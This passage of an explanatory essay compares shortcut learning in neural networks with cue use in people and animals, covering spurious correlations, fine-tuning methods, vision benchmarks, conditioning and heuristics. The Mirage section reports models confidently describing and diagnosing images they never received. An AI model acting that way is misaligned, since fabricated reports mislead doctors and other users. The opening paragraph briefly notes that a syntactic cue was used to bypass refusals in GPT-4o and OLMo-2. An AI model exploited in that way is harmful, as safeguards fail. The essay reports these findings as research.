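Text data has a similar structure. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib and colleagues (2025) studied the order of parts of speech in a sentence, which often correlates with subject area. If most geography questions in the training data share one sentence pattern, a model may treat that pattern as a sign of geography and give a geographical answer even when the question is about something else. Training OLMo-2 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters on artificial data with such a link could lower their accuracy on factual questions. The researchers also found signs of the problem in OLMo-2-7B, Llama-4-Maverick and GPT-4o, and could use it to get past the refusals of GPT-4o and a version of OLMo-2. They propose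 varying sentence structure more within each subject, a remedy that would also follow from the robot study.

### Planting cues in fine-tuning data

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further on examples of good answers. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, varied both the data and the method at this stage. They compared three methods:

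- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers word by word, using cross-entropy.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For each answer, let r be the logarithm of its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the original one. DPO minimises log(1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂))), where r₁ belongs to the preferred answer, r₂ to the rejected one, and β is a setting. This is two-label cross-entropy with β(r₁ − r₂) as the margin.
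- Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a "good" or "bad" mark for each answer, and weighs gains and losses in a way borrowed from psychological research on how people judge risk.

The researchers planted cues in 10% or 90% of the training data. In some datasets, every affected correct answer contained an irrelevant word or date that the rejected answers lacked. In others, the correct answers came from an unnaturally narrow range, such as the numbers 1 to 5. The researchers trained 162 models, one for each combination of nine kinds of training data, three sizes of Llama model, three methods and two levels of contamination.

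No method was best on every task. For questions about a document, SFT often scored about 40–48%, compared with 30–34% for DPO and KTO. On arithmetic problems, DPO and KTO did better than SFT at both 10% and 90% contamination. Raising contamination from 10% to 90% sharply lowered accuracy when the planted answers were all "no answer", but made little difference to arithmetic and sometimes helped. On two of the three instruction-following tasks, nearly every model did badly at both levels.

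The way the researchers restricted the answers helps explain the arithmetic result. They added a last step to a problem, such as dividing by 20, so that the correct result fell between 1 and 5. A model still had to do the sums to get these problems right, so the narrow range was unlikely to make it stop doing them.

The three methods don't train on the same correlation, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effect of method from that of data. SFT trains only on the good answers, so it can teach a model to mention dates but not that bad answers lack them. DPO trains on that contrast, and raising the probability of dates is an easy way to increase its margin. This difference could explain why SFT did better on documents, though not why it did worse at arithmetic. The scores also measure only accuracy, so a model could have lost points without relying on the planted cue.

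Answer length can be a spurious cue in preference data without anyone planting it. Shuieh and colleagues cite earlier findings that preference training can teach models little more than to write longer answers. If people prefer longer answers, the data contain the cue, but training may also exaggerate it. For example, if preferred answers were 10% longer than rejected ones and the trained model's answers became twice as long, the preference data alone couldn't account for the increase. Training on pairs of equal length would then show how much of the increase depends on the cue being in the data.

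### Answers about missing pictures

The models that most people now use can take pictures as well as text, and companies cite the models' scores on visual benchmarks as evidence that they understand what they see. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) tested models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on the benchmark questions without the pictures.

These are the results for two of them on three multiple-choice benchmarks, covering university subjects, medicine and microscopy. The scores without pictures come from the researchers' counts of correct answers:

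| Benchmark | Model | Guessing | Without pictures | With pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 25% | 47.9% | 76.0% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 25% | 44.6% | 81.0% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 20% | 43.9% | 65.5% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 20% | 37.9% | 77.8% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 20% | 43.8% | 61.5% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 20% | 32.1% | 68.8% |

Every score without pictures is well above guessing, so the benchmarks are flawed as tests of vision. The models may have used general knowledge, hints in the wording, or memories of test questions that had leaked into their training data. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on nearly 573,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. It beat all the leading models on held-out questions and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Like the classifiers that labelled hypotheses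 without premises, it shows how well a model can do using only part of the input. It doesn't show that the model knows more radiology than the radiologists, who hadn't trained on the benchmark's questions.

The headline figures overstate the problem, though. Asadi and colleagues report that models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without pictures, but this ratio gives credit for lucky guesses. GPT-5.1 kept 71% of its score on MicroVQA, but only 57% of the part above guessing. They also say that accuracy without pictures was always greater than the gain from adding them, which the table contradicts for Gemini 3 Pro on the medical and microscopy questions. (Those counts may come from separate runs.)

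They then tried to clean the benchmarks by deleting every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the picture. This removed 74–77% of the questions, and GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA, with pictures, fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. But three models choosing independently at random among five options would get at least one correct answer on 49% of questions, so the filter probably deleted many good questions too. The 15.4% score is also below chance. The remaining questions are those that all three models got wrong without the picture, so any hint the models still take from the wording is likely to mislead them.

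The table shows that the models do use pictures, since adding them raised accuracy by 18 to 40 points. More worryingly, when given a separate set of 200 open-ended questions with no pictures attached, the models confidently described details of the missing picture more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions common in benchmark testing, most did so 90–100% of the time. When repeatedly asked to diagnose medical images that weren't there, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases much more often than it reported a normal result or no diagnosis. If an upload fails, a doctor could receive a plausible report on an image the model never received.

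Inventing a missing picture is a different fault from ignoring a picture that is there, and the study doesn't establish that one causes the other. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model trained to give the right answer may learn to rely on the question alone. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, a paper from October 2026, turn this into a calculation. With answer A, picture V and question Q, the most that a model can lower its cross-entropy by looking at the picture is

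I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

the uncertainty about the answer given only the question, minus the uncertainty given both. For a yes-or-no question whose answer the picture settles, this is 0.69 if the wording gives nothing away. If the wording already points to the right answer 90% of the time, it is only 0.33.

Ahmed and colleagues therefore blame the training objective. But the quantity in the formula describes the dataset, and so does their other explanation, which is that training never includes a blank or mismatched picture. Their own experiments favour the data. They trained an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on different sets of examples, always using cross-entropy. The middle three columns show how often it then answered as if an invalid picture were the right one:

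| Training examples | Blank picture | Wrong picture, same field | Wrong picture, other field | Refused a valid picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Valid pictures only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Valid pictures, plus refusals of unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| Valid and blank pictures | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Valid, blank and both kinds of wrong picture | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

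Training only on valid pictures made the fault much worse, and including blank pictures fixed it only for blank pictures. By contrast, a new loss that taught the model to match questions with the right pictures raised the overall rate from 45.0% to 72.6% when used alone. Someone also had to decide that the model should decline when given a blank picture, which the original examples had not specified.

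Combining the new loss with the extra examples lowered the rate in all ten open models tested, from 45–88% to 3–18%. All these rates are probably too high, because human checkers confirmed only about 60% of the cases that the automatic judge flagged. Increasing model size helped less. Before the extra training, the rate was 45.0% for the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 28.1% for the one with 72 billion. In one run, the remedy also made InternVL3-8B refuse 44.3% of valid pictures, and its accuracy on them fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

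## How people and animals use cues and proxies, compared with networks

Animals and people also reach right answers through the wrong cues. In Germany in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. A commission found no trickery in 1904. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the horse could see and what the questioner knew. Hans gave 50 right answers out of 56 when he could see the questioner, but only 2 out of 35 when he couldn't. He also failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. People had been tensing up as the taps approached the right number, and Hans had learned to stop when they relaxed. *Gradient Starvation* likens networks' reliance on superficial correlations to this case.

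Geirhos and colleagues tell of rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint on the walls, and their apparent skill disappeared once the researchers controlled for smell. (The story comes from a conversation with a researcher in the early 1990s, not from a published experiment.)

Students who learn a chapter by rote can do well on a multiple-choice exam without understanding it, and as long as they get good grades they have little reason to change. Geirhos and colleagues cite evidence that essay questions discourage rote learning, because it usually fails on them. Most students know that the teacher wants them to understand the subject, and they memorise because the exam doesn't test understanding. A network in standard training, however, gets only the equivalent of the exam questions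 and answers.

Hans and the rats probably couldn't have done what people thought they were doing. The networks trained on Waterbirds could recognise the birds but often relied on the background anyway. A closer parallel would be an animal that can learn a cue but doesn't, because another cue is present.

### Overshadowing and blocking

Psychologists have studied such cases in conditioning experiments, in which a cue, such as a light, is repeatedly followed by something that matters to the animal, such as food or a shock. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* (Sosa and Treviño, 2026) explains two of the effects with the example of a squirrel looking for fallen fruit.

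Suppose fruit often lies under a tree that has a distinctive shape and, in one season, a strong smell. A squirrel that discovers the tree in that season learns to follow the smell, and fails to recognise the tree by its shape when the smell has gone. This is overshadowing, in which a noticeable cue prevents an animal from learning much about a less noticeable one. Another squirrel discovers the tree when it has no smell and learns to recognise it by its shape. When the smell appears, this squirrel learns little about it because the shape already predicts the fruit, an effect called blocking.

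The best-known explanation is the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Let V be how strongly a cue makes the animal expect the outcome. Each time the animal meets the cue, V changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV),

where λ is 1 if the outcome follows and 0 if it doesn't, and ΣV is the total expectation from all the cues present. The rate α depends on how noticeable the cue is, and β on the outcome. The part in brackets is the prediction error, and cues that occur together share it. With β = 1, α = 0.4 for a strong cue and α = 0.1 for a weak one, learning goes like this:

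| Pairings so far | V of strong cue | V of weak cue | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.175 | 0.125 |
| Many | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

The weak cue would eventually have reached a strength of 1 if it had appeared alone. In blocking, an earlier cue has already reached 1 when the new one appears, so the error is zero and the new cue gains nothing. The rule can also make a cue lose strength when the outcome follows it. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* gives the example of an animal that has fully learned two cues separately and then meets them together. The total expectation is 2, the error is 1 − 2 = −1, and both cues become weaker.

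The rule is also gradient descent on squared error in a linear model. If a cue is an input of size a with weight w, its contribution V is aw. A training step changes w in proportion to a times the error, so it changes V in proportion to a² times the error. The animal's α therefore corresponds to a², and the strong cue in the table acts like an input twice as large as the weak one. Larger features had the same advantage in the experiments on availability. With cross-entropy, the error never reaches zero, so gradient starvation slows the learning of a new cue but never completely blocks it.

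Animals do not follow the rule exactly. Sosa and Treviño cite experiments in which researchers produced overshadowing, then repeatedly presented the stronger cue without the outcome. Afterwards the animals responded to the weaker cue, so they must have learned something about it without showing it. Last-layer retraining revealed a similar hidden ability in networks.

It is also unclear how general blocking is. In the original experiment, Leon Kamin paired a noise with a shock until rats had learned the connection, then added a light to the noise. The rats learned little about the light. According to *Selectivity in associative learning*, researchers have repeated this result many times, with different kinds of learning and in people. But Sosa and Treviño describe 15 experiments by Maes and colleagues, in mice and several strains of rat, that all failed to find it. One reply was that some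 of those experiments used cues that differed too much in how noticeable they were. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, makes a similar point and also objects that Maes and colleagues relied on a single control procedure. In people, the effect can be small. About 200 participants in *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations* judged whether cues would cause an allergy. Their average rating was 0.55 for cues that should have been blocked and 0.61 for comparison cues.

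Whether cues compete also depends on the learner. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) looks for the two effects in the associations that transformers form while processing a single input. Some simplified transformers store these associations in a running memory. If the memory corrects its errors, an earlier cue blocks a later one. If it only records what occurs together, the later cue becomes as strong as it would have been without the earlier one. The paper reports overshadowing with every type of running memory, but not with softmax attention, the standard mechanism, which has no such memory.

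People can miss a useful cue for years. American law requires a lift to chime once if it is going up and twice if it is going down. In *Ears Wide Shut*, Stickgold, Okamoto and colleagues (2023) questioned 1,173 people, none of whom clearly knew this. In one experiment, 85% of participants assumed that a higher pitch meant "up", although lifts never use pitch that way. The researchers then blindfolded 20 people next to a bank of lifts and told them after each guess whether they were right. Most worked out the rule within about four arrivals.

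Stickgold and colleagues suggest blocking as one explanation, since passengers can usually see which way a lift is going. Another is that the brain may respond less to the second of two identical sounds. The result resembles the experiment in which networks ignored 49 complex features until researchers removed the simple one. But the blindfold wasn't the only difference from a normal lift ride, since participants were also listening for a clue and received immediate correction.

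### Take the best

Some psychologists regard ignoring cues as a sensible strategy. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996), Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe a rule called "take the best", which uses one cue at a time. Suppose someone has to say which of two towns is larger:

| Cue, most reliable first | How often it is right | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it the national capital? | 100% | No | No |
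| Does it have a top football team? | 90% | Yes | No |
| Does it have an intercity station? | 75% | No | Yes |
| Does it have a university? | 70% | No | Yes |

The second column gives each cue's validity. Among pairs in which only one town has the cue, validity is the share in which that town is larger. A and B don't differ on the capital cue, so the person moves on to the football cue and chooses A without considering the station or the university.

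If the cues are independent, a full calculation gives the same answer. Football favours A by 9 to 1. The station favours B by 3 to 1 and the university by 7 to 3, or 7 to 1 combined. The overall odds are therefore 9 to 7 in favour of A. But if B also had an advantage on a fifth cue that is right 60% of the time, the odds would become 10.5 to 9 in favour of B, although take the best would still choose A.

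Even so, take the best was at least as accurate as every method Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared it with in computer simulations, including multiple regression. Part of the reason is that the later cues often can't change the answer. If four yes-or-no cues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, each weight is larger than all the later ones combined, so the first cue that differs between two towns also determines which town has the higher weighted sum.

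Ignoring cues can also improve predictions, because a learner has to estimate how much weight to give each cue. Suppose a learner predicts a number from several uncorrelated cues, each with a variance of 1, and the noise in the data has variance σ². Estimating a cue's weight from n examples adds about σ²/n to the squared error of new predictions, while leaving out a cue with true weight w adds w². If σ² = 1 and w = 0.2, leaving the cue out adds 0.04. Including it adds about 0.1 with 10 examples and 0.01 with 100, so using the cue improves predictions only with more than about 25 examples. Gigerenzer (2008) therefore rejects the ideas that heuristics are always second best and that people use them only because their minds are limited.

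Someone who uses the take-the-best heuristic relies on a single cue, much like a network that classifies a bird by the background alone. But take-the-best ranks cues by how well they predict, while networks tend to rely on cues that are easy to extract. In the slab experiments, someone using take-the-best would have chosen one of the perfectly predictive features that the networks ignored.

People and networks also differ in what happens when a cue stops working. The take-the-best heuristic moves to the next cue only when the current one doesn't separate the options, so it doesn't protect against a cue that has become misleading. But a person using it can notice the mistakes and switch to another rule. Gigerenzer compares heuristics to the tools in a handyman's toolbox, each suited to certain problems. A deployed image classifier that relies on grass will keep doing so until someone retrains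 it.

People don't always switch to an easier strategy when they could. *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys but not humans show cognitive flexibility* describes a task in which monkeys and people learned a sequence of three choices, though in some trials a single choice was also enough. The monkeys were more flexible than the people about which strategy they used, but the people made the fewest mistakes. So networks aren't alone in sticking to a learned rule, although in this case the rule still worked and only required some extra effort.

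### Answering an easier question

Kahneman and Frederick (2002) propose in *Representativeness Revisited* that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one instead, usually without noticing. They call this attribute substitution.

Suppose someone describes a man as shy and tidy and asks whether he is more likely to be a librarian or a farmer. People can easily judge how much he resembles a typical librarian, but to judge the probability they also need to know how many librarians and farmers there are. If there are 20 farmers for every librarian, and the description fits 40% of librarians and 10% of farmers, it fits two farmers for every 0.4 librarians. The man is then five times as likely to be a farmer, but a person who judges by resemblance will say "librarian".

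Resemblance is often a good guide to probability, just as grass is often a good guide to the presence of cows, and both cues are easier to assess than what they indicate. Attribute substitution is closer to shortcut learning in this respect than the take-the-best heuristic is, because it holds that people use a cue because it comes to mind easily.

According to Kahneman and Frederick, deliberate reasoning can override an intuitive answer, but people usually monitor their intuitions only loosely. A person who learns how many farmers there are can see the mistake because they understood the original question. An ordinary image classifier has no separate process that checks whether "cow" is a sensible answer.

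"Substitution" also implies that an easier question replaced a harder one. We can ask a person which question they were trying to answer, but with a cow detector, only the designers have a question in mind. This supports the view that shortcut learning is partly a failure of specification. But people substitute easier questions even when told clearly which one to answer, so stating the task doesn't always prevent shortcuts.

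### New categories and a better cue

To compare people and networks directly, researchers have to give them the same task, and the results are easy to misread. Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for interpreting animal behaviour, and say that nobody should credit a network with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains its success. Chaz Firestone (2020) warned about the opposite mistake. According to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, he argued that a learner may have an ability but perform badly because of the test's design.

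Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, taught people and networks to sort unfamiliar objects into five categories. Each object consisted of coloured patches grouped into five straight segments, and the arrangement of the segments was its shape. Both shape and a second feature indicated the category. Depending on the experiment, the second feature was the position and colour of one patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole object.

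The researchers then tested which feature each learner had used. Some test pictures combined one category's shape with another category's non-shape feature. Others had only one of the two features. With five categories, guessing would be right 20% of the time.

In the first three experiments, people relied on shape when shape and another feature were both always present in training. They scored 20–24% on pictures with only the other feature, so they had learned essentially nothing about it. When the other feature was the whole object's colour, 12 people relied mainly on shape and 13 on colour, but hardly anyone learned both. A ResNet-50 learned something about shape in most experiments but relied more on the other feature.

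Malhotra and colleagues then removed the shape from 20% of the training pictures, while the other feature remained a perfect guide. Someone who relied on shape and guessed when it was missing could get at most 84% of the training pictures right (80% plus a fifth of the other 20%). In the first three experiments, people still relied on shape and scored 18–24% on pictures with only the other feature. When that feature was overall colour, the number of people relying on shape fell from 12 to 7 out of 25. The network switched almost entirely to the more predictive feature.

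On this task, people's behaviour looks more like a shortcut than the network's does. People relied on a familiar cue and missed a better one, while the network followed the evidence in its training data. An ideal statistical learner without prior preferences would have learned both features, but neither people nor the network did. Nothing in the data made shape the core feature, so if the designers had wanted learners to sort objects by the colour of one segment, the network would have passed and people would have failed.

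The researchers next removed consistent shapes altogether, so that people had only the other feature to learn:

| Only feature that predicted the category | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Colour of the whole object | 98.7% |
| Average size of the patches | 52.4% |
| Colour of one segment | 21.5% |
| Position and colour of one patch | 17.5% |

The network learned all four. People partly learned patch size here but not when shape was also available, which looks like overshadowing. They didn't learn the last two at all, so competition from shape can't be the whole explanation. People could see the patches, because in another test they accurately pointed out where a patch had been. Malhotra and colleagues then told a new group which feature to look for, gave them three seconds per picture instead of one and offered more money, but accuracy for segments and patches stayed at chance.

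To see whether experience could give a network a similar preference for shape, the researchers repeated the experiments with a ResNet-50 pretrained on the repainted ImageNet pictures. It used shape more than before when both features were perfectly predictive. When the other feature was more predictive, the network relied on that feature instead, even when the researchers trained only the last layer.

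This is weaker evidence against learned preferences than it seems. The network may have been using local contours, in which case it never had a preference like people's. Even if it had one, freezing the earlier layers wouldn't have preserved it, because a new last layer alone can change which features a network relies on.

### Simple rules first

In other experiments, people and networks behave more alike. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From simple to complex*, had 87 people learn to tell "good" bees from "bad" ones. The bees differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs. Each feature had two possible values, making eight different bees. A rule based on one feature, such as "short wings are good", did better than guessing but got some bees wrong. People saw all eight bees in each of 48 rounds and got feedback after every answer. The researchers also trained small networks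 with one hidden layer of 20 units on the same classifications, using three numbers to represent the features.

Both people and networks learned the bees that fit a simple rule faster than the exceptions. Rubruck and colleagues also measured the complexity of the rules by their sensitivity, which is how many of the three features would change the answer if changed alone. Sensitivity is 0 for a rule that always gives the same answer, 1 for a rule based on a single feature, and 3 for a rule in which changing any feature always reverses the answer. Average sensitivity increased during training in both people and networks.

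The networks started with small random weights and no previous training, so a learner doesn't need a lifetime of data to learn simple rules first. But the researchers gave them the three features directly as numbers, so the experiment provides little evidence about features that are hard to extract, such as a bird in a photograph.

Afterwards, people classified bees with one feature hidden and no feedback. The more they had relied on a feature during learning, the more they relied on it in this test, even though they had learned to do better than the simple rule. This finding comes from only 20 of the 87 people, all of whom had learned one type of classification and finished with accuracy above 87.5%. Rubruck and colleagues don't report the same test for networks. Falling back on a simple rule may be reasonable, because people can't always apply the full rule when a feature is hidden.

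### Preferring the simpler explanation

Preferring a simple explanation can be good statistics. Suppose a point on a screen came either from a dot or from somewhere along a line four units long, with random scatter that has a standard deviation of 1. The point is equally far from the dot and from the middle of the line, which is the nearest part of the line. The middle explains the point as well as the dot does, but the rest of the line explains it less well. The average probability over the whole line is only about 60% of the probability from the dot, so the dot is the better guess.

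Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, used tasks of this kind to measure people's preference for simplicity. Participants saw ten scattered points and two shapes and had to say which shape the points came from. Another group saw the same kinds of display but only had to say which shape was closer to the centre of the points, which makes complexity irrelevant. The researchers calculated how strongly four kinds of complexity affected people's choices, relative to distance:

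| What makes a shape complex | Which shape did the points come from? | Which shape is closer? |
|---|---|---|
| More dimensions, such as a line instead of a dot | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| Best-fitting place is at its end | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Larger size | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Its curvature | 2.21 | 2.27 |
| Ideal value for all four | 1 | 0 |

People in the second group had much the same preferences for simplicity, even though these could only cause mistakes. Networks trained on the first task had preferences close to the ideal, while those trained on the second had almost none. Piasini and colleagues conclude that the networks preferred simplicity only when trained to do so.

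This doesn't contradict the evidence for simplicity bias, which concerns the functions that networks learn, not their choice between explanations of noisy data. A network could learn a simple function of distance first and have no preference between dots and lines.

The comparison is also uneven because the networks trained on correct answers for their particular task, while people got instructions and a short practice session, then feedback only once every 100 trials. In the first task, the right preference for simplicity raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, so people had little chance of noticing whether theirs was too strong or too weak. Instructions did not remove the preference, but thousands of trials with corrections might.

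### Children and networks under fairer conditions

Firestone proposed three rules for comparing people and machines fairly. Researchers should give machines the constraints people have, give people the constraints machines have, and adapt the task to each when the same version wouldn't suit both. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, tried to follow these rules when comparing 24 children aged five to seven with a convolutional network.

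The children learned six made-up categories, such as "modis", defined by size, shape or surface pattern. For each category they saw six pairs of objects, for six seconds each. The experimenter named the modis in one, three or all six of the pairs, and otherwise told the child to look. Well-matched pairs made the relevant feature easy to spot, while in other pairs different features distracted from it. Then the children picked out the modis among 12 new objects. The network trained on the same kinds of pairs.

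| Feature and pairs | Children, one named pair | Network, one named pair | Children, six named pairs | Network, six named pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, well matched | 100% | 53% | 96% | 80% |
| Shape, poorly matched | 79% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Pattern, well matched | 100% | 68% | 100% | 90% |
| Pattern, poorly matched | 81% | 72% | 82% | 93% |
| Size, well matched | 69% | 91% | 100% | 90% |
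| Size, poorly matched | 56% | 100% | 48% | 100% |

Shape was easy for the children but the hardest feature for the network, while size was the reverse. Averaging over all conditions would have hidden this difference. Extra names also helped the children little overall, but they usually improved the network's performance.

The individual figures are rough because each of the children's scores comes from only about eight attempts. The network also had an advantage when the experimenter didn't name the objects in a pair, because it was still given information about whether they belonged to the same category, while the children had to work that out. The scoring differed too. A child's score was the share of the six modis that the child picked out, so a child who picked every object would have scored 100%, while the network's score counted mistakes on all the objects. The extra information and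 the scoring are unlikely to explain the contrast between shape and size, because they applied to every feature.

Malhotra and colleagues' comparison meets Firestone's rules less well. Their participants saw 300 training pictures for a second each, while the network went through 2,000 pictures repeatedly until its loss stopped improving. The researchers acknowledge that some people might have switched to using patch size with much more practice. They also tried various presentation times, networks and training settings, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

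### A lifetime of data or built-in limits

People's preference for shape may come from experience. Shape is a good guide to what most objects are, and adults have had decades to learn this. Malhotra and colleagues cite studies in which intensive teaching of new categories produced a preference for shape in very young children. Qiu and Leong cite a study in which simple networks learned a preference for shape from as few as three or four examples.

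This shows that suitable data can produce a preference for shape, but not that people acquire it the same way. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) stress a similar distinction between mechanisms that are sufficient for a task and those that are necessary.

Malhotra and colleagues think built-in limits play a key role. To learn which segment's colour matters, a person may have to remember five colours from each picture and compare them with those in earlier pictures of the same category. This could exceed what people can hold in visual memory, which would explain why telling them the relevant feature didn't help. A memory limit explains less convincingly why they ignored patch size, which people could partly learn when no shape was present. A learned habit of looking at shape would explain that result just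 as well.

The argument that experience isn't enough to explain people's preference for shape rests on how easily the networks changed. Even a network that had learned to prefer shape lost that preference when the new pictures favoured something else. But fine-tuning minimises the loss on the new pictures only, so it doesn't protect what the network learned before. People's earlier experience continues to influence them, and 300 pictures at a second each take only five minutes. A learner that gave equal weight to everything it had ever seen would barely change its preferences in that time, even with unlimited memory. How quickly new data displace old is a property of the learner, so the comparison shows a difference between people and networks, but it doesn't show that people's preference for shape is built in.

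It is also hard to say where a person's data end and the learner begins. Memory limits are part of the learner today, but natural selection shaped the brain in response to earlier generations' surroundings. Malhotra and colleagues used pretrained networks partly because both evolution and learning contribute to human vision. Pretraining raises the same difficulty for networks. A pretrained network's preferences come partly from data if the starting point is its random initial weights, but they are part of its inductive bias if the starting point is the start of fine-tuning.
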